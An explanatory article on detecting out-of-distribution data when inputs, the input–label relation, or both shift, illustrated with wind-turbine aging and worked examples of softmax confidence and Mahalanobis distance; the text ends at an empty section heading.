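# Out-of-distribution detection when both the inputs and their relation to the labels can shift

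## What can change between training and use?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives data of a kind that its training data did not cover. A supervised model learns from examples that pair an input X with a label Y, the value to predict. The label may be a class, such as "cat", or a number, such as a wind turbine's output in kilowatts. Training relies on later data coming from the same source as the examples, but often they do not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes including blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, and training data that covered the world unevenly. It also describes a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.

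### Inputs and the rule that links them to labels

The source of the data has a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each input occurring together with each label. The product rule of probability splits it into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. In a combined shift, both change.

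*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a toy example with one numeric input, x, and two classes. In training, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), so class 1 is likely when x is above zero. Moving the clusters to −1 and 1 while keeping the formula produces covariate shift. Keeping the clusters but changing the formula so that class 1 is likely only between −2 and 2 produces concept shift. This change raises the probability of class 1 at x = −1 from 0.7% to 99.3%, although inputs of −1 are exactly as common as before.

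(The joint distribution also splits the other way, into P(Y) and P(X|Y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues use that version where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. For a model that predicts Y from X, the first version is the natural one.)

Wind power provides real examples of every case, with X as the weather and Y as the power a turbine produces. The offshore turbine in *Short and long-term wind turbine power output prediction* (2017) starts to feed the grid at a wind speed of 4 m/s, typically reaches its full 2 MW at 16 m/s and disconnects at 25 m/s. This relation between wind speed and power is roughly P(Y|X), and it drifts as the turbine wears. *A Probabilistic Baseline Learning Framework for SCADA-Based Wind Turbine Aging Diagnosis* (Wang and Vidal, 2026) fitted a model to turbine records from 2017 and used it to estimate what the same turbines would have produced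 later if they had stayed healthy. By 2021 and early 2022, one 2.3 MW turbine was producing about 40–60 kW less than in 2017 at several wind speeds between 6 and 10 m/s.

Suppose a forecasting model learns from a turbine's first year, when a wind of 8 m/s gave 800 kW on average. Those two numbers are invented, but the 50 kW loss in the table is the middle of the range that Wang and Vidal measured.

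| Case | Inputs | Rule from inputs to labels | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Same | Same | 8 m/s at 10 °C, healthy turbine: about 800 kW |
| Covariate shift | Changed | Same | 8 m/s at −15 °C, colder than any training day, healthy turbine: more than 800 kW, because cold air is denser |
| Concept shift | Same | Changed | 8 m/s at 10 °C, aged turbine: about 750 kW |
| Combined shift | Changed | Changed | 8 m/s at −15 °C, aged turbine: the cold raises output and the wear lowers it |

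Covariate shift can also occur in less unusual weather, because P(X) can change a good deal within the support of the training distribution, the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. He and Sick (2021) present *CLeaR*, a forecasting system that retrains itself on data it predicts badly. They split 10,000 hourly records from a European wind farm into four consecutive periods, and the centre of the weather data moved around a circle from one period to the next. They also infer a change in P(Y|X) from a plot of power against the main weather component. This is less convincing because the plot shows the two quantities jointly, so it would change even if only the weather had changed. Wang and Vidal's comparison at matched wind speeds is better evidence that P(Y|X) drifts.

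How fast it drifts is less certain. Staffell and Green (2014), in *How does wind farm performance decline with age?*, put the loss for British wind farms at 1.6% of output a year. *How Does Wind Project Performance Change with Age in the United States?* reports 0.53% a year for older plants and 0.17% for newer ones over their first ten years. Louise Hanne of 3E presented a study of 215 turbines in Belgium, France and Ireland in WindEurope's *Posters* (2025). It found a loss of 0.36% a year after excluding downtime and changes in the surroundings. All of these yearly losses are smaller than the change in output that the weather causes within an hour.

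The rule may also change for only some inputs. Wang and Vidal found that the loss was smaller and more erratic at wind speeds above about 12 m/s. This is because the turbine's controls increasingly hold the output at its rated level in strong winds, so an aged turbine can produce as much power as a new one.

Which kind of shift a change counts as also depends on what X contains. The inputs to Wang and Vidal's model are wind speed and its variability, temperature, wind direction and the direction the turbine faces. They do not include turbine wear, so wear appears as a change in P(Y|X). If they included a perfect measure of wear, the same wear would count as covariate shift.

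Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned combined shifts only for completeness. They thought these shifts were rarer than the others and so hard to handle that they wrote, "we currently consider them impossible to solve". In power forecasting, combined shifts are now considered normal. He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026) assume in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* that the inputs drift and that their relationship to the target changes.

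### Two meanings of "concept shift"

The term "concept shift" has two meanings. It can refer to a change in P(Y|X), as above, or to the appearance of classes that were absent in training, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox.

Some papers formally define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) but also use the term for the appearance of new classes. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, take their formal definition from Moreno-Torres and colleagues: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. They remark that with images this rarely happens without some change in P(X), and relax the second condition to "approximately the same". Their test case is a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then given images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are all different. The survey *Handling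 Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains concept shift in its abstract by "the emergence of novel classes", but its formal definition requires only a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes.

Other papers, including *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), use a separate term, semantic shift, for the new-class case. From here on, semantic shift means new classes, and concept shift means only a change in P(Y|X).

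A detector may be able to flag a fox from the picture alone, because a fox does not look quite like a cat or a dog, but it cannot tell from the weather that a turbine has aged. A good result on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is therefore no evidence that a detector will identify a change in the relation between inputs and labels, even if the paper calls the experiment a test of concept shift.

### One input, one pair, or a whole distribution

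"Detecting a shift" can mean any of three tasks, and they call for different data.

The most common approach is to judge one input before its label is known. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a statistical test on a single sample. The test computes a number from x and rejects the hypothesis that x came from the training distribution if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A reading of −15 °C should fail this test, but a reading of 8 m/s at 10 °C should pass whatever the state of the turbine, because the weather is normal.

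Judging an input-label pair requires the label as well as the input. For a wind turbine, this means checking whether 750 kW is a plausible output at a wind speed of 8 m/s and a temperature of 10 °C. A pair is novel if the training distribution does not account for it, whether because of the input, the label or their combination. One pair is seldom enough to show that something has changed, because even a healthy turbine underperforms in some 15-minute periods.

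Detecting a shift in a whole distribution takes many samples. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) compares a window of recent data with a reference window and describes single-sample detection as poorly suited to this task. For example, every hourly reading from July may be familiar from the training year, yet the month as a whole does not resemble a random sample from that year. Conversely, a single freak reading does not mean that the climate has changed.

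### Uncertainty, likelihood and scores

The forecast from Wang and Vidal's model is a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation both depend on the weather. On the three turbines they report, the average error on healthy test data was about 15–19 kW, so 20 kW is a reasonable standard deviation for the example. At 8 m/s and 10 °C, the forecast then has a mean of 800 kW and a standard deviation of 20 kW.

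That spread is aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the label that more data cannot remove because it comes from noise in the data. Turbine records usually store ten-minute averages, and two periods with the same average wind can contain quite different gusts. More records of this kind would only give a better estimate of the spread.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A common way to measure it is to train several networks separately, as a deep ensemble, and calculate how much their predictions differ. Suppose five networks forecast 797, 799, 800, 801 and 803 kW for the ordinary day, with a standard deviation of 2 kW. For the day at −15 °C they forecast 760, 790, 830, 870 and 900 kW, with a standard deviation of 51 kW. If the training data included a few cold winters, the five forecasts for that day would differ less.

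The label likelihood is the probability or density that a model gives to the observed label at the observed input. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 and the animal is a dog, the label likelihood is 0.3. For a numeric label such as power, it is the height of the model's bell curve at the observed value. In the turbine example, that height is 0.020 per kW at the model's best guess of 800 kW and 0.0009 per kW at the aged turbine's output of 750 kW, which is about 23 times lower.

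A detection score is a number computed for a sample and compared with a threshold to decide whether the sample is novel. The simplest score for the turbine is the size of the forecast error. With a threshold of 40 kW, an output of 750 kW scores 50 and sets off an alarm. (Higher means more novel here. Many papers, *ImageNet-OOD* among them, turn the scale round and flag low scores.)

A false alarm is an alarm on a familiar sample. If the noise follows the bell curve, a healthy turbine's output differs from its forecast by more than 40 kW in 4.6% of readings. With a reading every ten minutes, or 144 a day, that makes six or seven false alarms daily. The same threshold catches about 69% of the aged turbine's readings. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more of those readings. Monitors that track a whole stream of readings can give a stronger guarantee. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring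 with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) limits the chance of even one false alarm during an entire run to 1%.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a detector scores a random novel sample above a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. At 8 m/s and 10 °C, a random reading from the aged turbine will show a larger error than one from the healthy turbine about 93% of the time. The same detector raises six or seven false alarms a day, even though an AUROC of 93% would look respectable in a results table.

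### When the label arrives

Forecast error and label likelihood both need the label, and how soon it comes varies greatly between applications.

In forecasting, one only has to wait for the label. He and Sick's inputs are weather forecasts made 24 hours ahead, and the label is the wind farm's average power over the forecast hour, which its meters supply once that hour has passed. That is too late to correct the forecast for that hour, but not the following ones. The wait is even shorter when predicting how a physical system will move. In *Mixture of Basis for Interpretable Continual Learning with Distribution Shifts*, Xu, Ganesh and Pasula (2022) test their system partly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The system predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action, so the label arrives one time step later. Their Out-of-Distribution Detection Score (ODDS) combines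 uncertainty before the label arrives with likelihood afterwards.

In classification, labels are usually harder to get. A photograph has no label until somebody looks at it and writes one down, so Dadalto and colleagues assume that class labels are not available right after a prediction. Sometimes the model's own decisions prevent a label from ever existing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where applicants whom the previous model rejected cannot serve as training data for the next one. They never received a loan, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it. If such applicants have since become reliable payers, P(Y|X) has changed for people about whom the lender collects no labels.

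## Why are combined shifts harder to detect than single ones?

A combined shift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so it often produces more detectable change than a single shift does, but it is hard to tell that P(Y|X) is part of that change. This requires labels for inputs where the training data were sufficient to establish the original relation between inputs and labels. Average prediction error can stay level or even fall while both P(X) and P(Y|X) change.

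### Detectors that read only the input

Let s(x) be any detection score that depends on the input alone, with an alarm whenever s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the new one. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm under P, and the detection rate is the same probability under Q. In a pure concept shift Q(X) = P(X), so at every threshold

detection rate = Q(s(X) > t) = P(s(X) > t) = false-alarm rate

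and the AUROC is 50%. If a detector raises an alarm on 5% of the healthy turbine's weather readings, it also raises one on 5% of the aged turbine's. The choice of s makes no difference, so the result covers softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, the two standard scores in the next section. A window of many independent inputs does not help either, because the whole window has the same distribution before and after. Nor does it help to let the model's own prediction stand in for the missing label, as Dadalto and colleagues do in their window test, because the model computes that prediction from x.

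The argument depends on labels not feeding back into later inputs. If a forecasting model takes the last hour's power as an input, wear changes P(X) too. The same happens with the simulated robot HalfCheetah, where the state the model must predict becomes part of its next input.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) states the same limit for detectors that monitor data streams without labels. This limit is easy to miss because the literature on streams uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). For example, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for detecting concept drift in a "label-less setting", but the algorithm can only respond to changes that show up in the inputs.

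A combined shift changes P(X), so an input-only detector can raise an alarm, but the alarm doesn't show whether P(Y|X) has changed too. For example, the same cold spell might hit a healthy turbine or one whose P(Y|X) has changed with age. P(X) is the same in both cases, so every input-only detector raises alarms at the same rate.

Such alarms also don't reliably show whether the model is making more mistakes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% after the first step and 55.2% after the second. A detector that rejected every image brightened by one step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The network also misclassified some of the unaltered images, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would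 let those through.

The tests in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) have the same problem. They compare P(X) with Q(X), but the paper points out that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that the error on new data can't be computed without labels. To work around this, the paper trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, gets true labels for the inputs it most confidently calls new, and checks the original model on those. This is a sensible use of a small labelling budget, but it still requires someone to supply labels.

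### When training without labels must fail

An input-only detector may also miss information that x contains. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a simple example with two inputs whose correlation rises from 0 to 0.2. Each input's own distribution stays the same, so a test that checks them one at a time misses the change.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that a much larger loss of this kind can occur when a detector relies on a network that learned without labels. Such a network trains on a surrogate task, for example working out how far somebody has rotated an image. Their theorem needs four conditions:

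- The input consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The answer to the surrogate task depends only on x₁.
- The class labels depend only on x₂.
- The network's internal representation z keeps only what the surrogate task requires.

Under these conditions z contains no information about x₂, and therefore none about the classes. Selecting the training images by class does not change this, because it restricts x₂ but leaves the distribution of x₁, which is independent of x₂, the same. Familiar and new classes then produce the same distribution of z, so any score computed from z separates them no better than chance. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

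The last condition is an idealisation, since real networks usually keep some information that their task does not need. For such networks, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the error rate. This bound rises as the information about the labels shrinks.

To see how far real detectors suffer from this, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes within a single dataset and used them as the novel samples. Familiar and novel images then look very much alike, and the same face may even appear in both groups with different expressions. They used seven facial expressions, 196 types of car and 101 kinds of food, and repeated each experiment three times. These are the average AUROCs in per cent:

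| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, softmax confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR (learns to match altered copies of an image), Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation prediction, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion model that fills in masked parts, perceptual distance | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN (pretrained on captioned images), "agree to differ" score | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

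Most detectors trained without labels perform close to chance. CLIPN does well on cars and food, which Yang and colleagues attribute to captions in its pretraining data that name car makes and dishes. Captions with the word "angry" were less useful because some of those pictures show a fist and no face. SimCLR also does reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes look less alike.

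These results concern semantic shift, and "unlabeled" here means without labels in training. Once in use, every detector in the table, including the one in the first row, receives only the picture. Training labels help that detector because a surprised face looks different from an angry one, and Yang and colleagues assume that the label is a fixed function of x. In a concept shift, the same x comes with a different label, so training labels don't help, and all five detectors would score 50% if P(X) stayed the same. Detecting a concept shift requires labels that arrive after the change.

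### Outside the training support

Even new labels cannot show whether the labelling rule has changed if the new inputs lie outside the training support, because there are no old labels there to compare them with. Suppose two rules, f and g, agree on every input in the training support and differ outside it. Any training set is equally probable under both, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. Now suppose the inputs move outside the support and the labels there follow f. This is a covariate shift if the old rule was f and a combined shift if it was g, but the data are identical in both cases.

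A detector's output therefore depends on how its model extrapolates. Suppose the turbine is again running at 8 m/s, but at −15 °C, colder than any training day. At a given air pressure, air at −15 °C is about 10% denser than at 10 °C, and below the rated output, power is roughly proportional to density. A healthy turbine should then produce about 877 kW instead of 800 kW. If wear reduces output by 50 kW here as well, the aged turbine produces 827 kW. Comparing this with the forecast of a model that includes air density shows the 50 kW shortfall, but a model that ignores temperature forecasts 800 kW, so the worn turbine seems to outperform a new one. The five networks from the earlier example forecast 830 kW on average for this day, so the shortfall would appear to be only 3 kW.

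Physics settles whether the relation between inputs and labels changed here, but it is an assumption from outside the data. Without such an assumption, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, regard the question as meaningless, because they count a difference in P(Y|X=x) as a change only if x can occur at both times.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, take the same view and compare the two rules only on inputs that both distributions share. With p(x) and q(x) as the old and new input densities, they weight each input in proportion to

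p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only if both densities are large. An input with p = q = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.05. If q falls to 0.001, the weight drops to about 0.001, some 50 times lower.

One reason a covariate shift makes a simultaneous concept shift harder to detect is that, as the inputs move further from the old data, fewer new labels fall where the old relation between inputs and labels is known. If 1% of 1,000 new readings from a turbine fall in the region shared with the old data, only ten can be used to check whether aging has changed that relation.

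### Two shifts can cancel in the average error

A shift in the inputs can hide a shift in their relation to the labels, even when every input is familiar and every label is available. Suppose the label noise has variance 4 for half the inputs and variance 1 for the other half. A model that predicts the true mean everywhere has a mean squared error of 2.5. Then all inputs move to the low-noise half and the true mean moves by 1, but the model stays the same. Its error falls to 2, even though its predictions are now off by 1.

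At any input, the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the square of the amount by which the model misses the true mean. (The cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero.) That gives:

| Case | Average noise variance | Squared change in the mean | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Covariate shift only | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Concept shift only | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
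| Combined shift | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The concept shift alone raises the error by 40%, which a monitor with enough samples would detect. Combined with the covariate shift, it lowers the error by 20%, so an alarm triggered only by rising error does not go off. If the mean moved by 1.22 instead of 1, the two shifts together would leave the error unchanged at 2.5. A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and signal a concept shift when there is none. If all inputs move to the noisy half and the rule stays the same, the error rises to 4.

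In this example, only the average squared error hides the change. Within the quiet half, the squared error doubles from 1 to 2, so a monitor that compares each error with the noise expected for that input can still detect the change. The average signed error would also move from 0 to 1, unless the true mean rises for half of the inputs and falls for the rest. Similarly, wear on the turbine reduces its power only slightly in winds above about 12 m/s, so a stormy month can hide the wear in the average error.

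Hinder and colleagues show that classifiers have a related problem. For example, a classifier that assigns class 1 to every input above an adjustable threshold can split nine possible inputs in only ten ways. The number of errors can take only ten values (0 to 9), so there are at most 100 combinations of split and error count. But there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to label the inputs, so some different labelings must share both the best threshold and the number of errors. If the true labeling changes from one of these to another, neither the best classifier nor its error rate changes. Their theorem extends this argument to every class of binary classifiers with limited complexity, but it doesn't show that such changes are common.

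### What remains possible with labels

With labels and enough data, a detector can in principle find any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), including any combined shift. Hinder and colleagues contrast this with detecting whether P(Y|X) has changed, which no detector can do for every distribution. That requires testing whether the label still depends on time once the input is known, which is a test of conditional independence. Such tests need assumptions about the distribution. For example, a valid test exists for Gaussian data.

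Their experiments also suggest that combined shifts are not always harder to detect than single ones. They trained eight kinds of classifier on ten datasets and used six detectors to monitor the errors as the inputs, the rule or both changed. Most of the detectors raised no alarms. Overall, combined shifts were the easiest to detect, followed by concept shifts and then covariate shifts. A likely reason is that the researchers changed the rule by switching labels, which is hard to mask and much more drastic than a change like slow wear on a turbine.

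In a second experiment, P(Y|X) changed only once, at the same time as the inputs. At other points in the stream, only the inputs changed. The results below are averages over 200 runs on electricity-price data. Each column shows the number of stretches of the stream in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | No new shift (of 7) | Covariate shift only (of 4) | Combined shift (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
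| DDM, monitoring a nearest-neighbour model's errors | 5.38 | 3.58 | 0.96 |
| KSWIN, monitoring a rule learner's errors | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| ShapeDD, which does not use prediction errors | 0.21 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

DDM almost always catches the combined shift, but only because it raises alarms nearly everywhere. ShapeDD raises few alarms when nothing changes, but it often responds to covariate shifts as well. KSWIN comes close to the desired behavior, but on a dataset of forest types it caught the combined shift in only 18% of runs. Hinder and colleagues recommend first finding when anything changed, then using a separate test to check whether the relation between inputs and labels changed.

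### How often does P(Y|X) change?

Input-only detectors would be good enough if P(Y|X) rarely changed. The best evidence comes from tabular data, where each input is a row of recorded facts such as age, occupation and education. Liu and colleagues trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They attributed the loss of accuracy that remained on inputs shared by both datasets to a change in P(Y|X), and the rest to a change in P(X).

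| Training data → new data | Subject | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Moved house in the past year | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
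| 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

Several of these are clearly combined shifts. Between California and Oregon, about 13 points of the drop in accuracy come from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), and 9 from a change in the inputs. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and new data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They attribute most of the drop to changes in P(Y|X) in 80% of these pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their results section.

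Later studies also found mainly changes in P(Y|X). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,650 pairs, all between US states. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), a version of the original study, examined 172 pairs from eight datasets.

These figures don't measure how common concept shift is in general, because the 169 pairs include only cases where accuracy fell sharply and so leave out harmless covariate shifts. Most of the pairs also compare different places, whereas a deployed model is often used in one place over time. P(X) matters more in the table's only comparison over time than in any of the others.

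Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data because important variables are missing, as turbine wear was missing from the weather data. For example, two people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less often with images, because people usually label an image by looking at it, and it contains most of the information they need.

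For changes over time, the evidence is thin partly because nobody knows when shifts in real data happened. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that researchers rely heavily on synthetic streams or insert shifts into real ones. Others treat higher accuracy after an alarm as evidence that the alarm was right, but each alarm makes the model retrain on recent data, which can help even if nothing has changed. On a standard stream of electricity-price data, adding a drift detector that triggered retraining from scratch raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but repeating the previous label was 84.8% accurate.

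## What do softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance detect?

Softmax confidence is low when a classifier gives no class a clear lead. Mahalanobis distance is large when the network's features for an input lie far from those of its training examples. Both depend on the input alone, so neither can detect a pure concept shift. Both can detect changes in P(X), but they often flag different inputs, because an input that resembles the training data can still be hard to classify, and the classifier can be confident about an unusual one.

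### Softmax confidence

A neural classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_C of its C classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability, is the largest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way to detect novel inputs. Subtracting it from 1 gives a detection score that is higher for more novel inputs. Here are four invented images for a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck:

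| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.064 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 0.426 |
| C | 14, 11, 10 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.064 |
| D | 20, 15, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.007 |

With a threshold of 0.3, only image B sets off an alarm. Image C has much larger logits than A but the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Image D's logits are ten times those of B, which keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 57% to 99%.

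Hendrycks and Gimpel's reason for using this score was an observation: correctly classified examples tend to have a higher maximum probability than misclassified or novel ones. They also warned against reading the number as the chance that the model is right. Softmax uses the exponential function, so small changes in the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, and a nearly even split between classes is rare even for novel inputs. Some of their results show how a detector can work in spite of this:

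| Training data | Novel data | Average confidence on novel data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text, word by word | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the AUROC was still 90%. The threshold has to be set using the confidence on familiar data, because an alarm triggered by confidence below 50% would rarely go off. In the last row, the model labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, and the score did little better than guessing because the weblogs closely resembled newspaper text.

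This paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The survey also credits it with showing that a model of P(Y|X) can help detect novel inputs without a model of P(X). This was surprising because training does not require such a model to have low confidence on inputs absent from the training data.

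### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that the softmax confidence of ReLU networks, a very common type of network, almost always ends up high as inputs move further from the training data.

A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number t. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that beyond some value of t, a single affine function describes the network for good. From there on each logit changes at a constant rate:

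z_k(t) = a_k + b_k t

The class with the largest b_k eventually takes the lead, and its lead keeps growing. With two classes and a lead of 0.5t, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. Confidence approaches 100% unless two classes tie for the largest b_k, which would be a coincidence.

This argument applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not determine the network's confidence on a photograph of a fox. For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues train the network to give low confidence far from its training data. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the training data.

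A network can also be highly confident on novel inputs whose pixel values are within the normal range. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. A network can tell cars from trucks by a few features, and a dog may happen to resemble a truck in those features.

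An unfamiliar object can even raise a classifier's confidence. Researchers trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. To isolate the effect of these artefacts on the predictions, they then tested the classifiers on images with a ruler or an annotation and on copies with it edited out. In some cases the artefact made the model more confident, partly because of correlations in the training data. For example, if most training images with straight dark edges had the same diagnosis, the edge of a ruler could push the model further towards that diagnosis. A detector that flags low confidence would then score the image with the ruler as more familiar than the copy without it.

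### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its position among the training examples instead. They use the features f(x), the list of numbers that a network computes in the layer just before the logits. The method takes an existing classifier and needs no retraining:

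1. Compute f(x) for every training example.
2. Average the features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each example's features the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. It records how much each feature varies within classes, and how the features vary together.
4. For a new input, find the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

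As a formula, the detection score is

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues negate the distance, so that high values mean familiar. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar examples vary a lot.

Suppose there are only two features and two classes. The mean for cats is (0, 0) and the mean for dogs is (8, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance to a class mean is then

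(difference in feature 1)² / 4 + (difference in feature 2)²

If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 5% of its examples lie more than 6 from the class mean on this scale, so 6 is a reasonable threshold. The last column of the table gives the softmax confidence of a classifier built from these two distributions, assuming cats and dogs are equally common.

| Features | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Mahalanobis score | Softmax confidence |
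|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 99.97% |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 88.1% |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 25 | 9 | 99.97% |
| (0, 30) | 900 | 916 | 900 | 99.97% |

The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same Euclidean distance from the cat mean, but (0, 3) is much more unusual because cats vary less in that direction. The Mahalanobis test flags only (0, 3), whereas softmax confidence ranks (3, 0) as the more unusual point. The point (4, 0), halfway between the classes, has the lowest possible softmax confidence but passes the Mahalanobis test.

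In the last row, moving from (0, 0) to (0, 30) adds 900 to both distances. Softmax confidence doesn't reflect this increase because it depends only on the difference between the distances, which stays at 16.

The same cancellation appears in Lee and colleagues' justification for the method. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, all classes share Σ and all are equally common, then the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−d_c/2), where d_c is the squared distance to its mean. Multiplying out d_c gives

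d_c = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The rest is linear in f, exactly like the logits of a neural network's last layer, so Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also follow such Gaussian distributions. This is plausible, but it does not follow logically, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are far from Gaussian.

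Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score detected photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 89.9% and Mahalanobis distance 93.9%. Two additions raised this to 99.1%, so the plain distance accounted for less than half of the total improvement over softmax confidence. The first addition changes every pixel slightly to bring the features closer to the nearest class mean, which separated familiar and novel images better. The second adds up scores from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples.

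### The distance depends on what the network has learned

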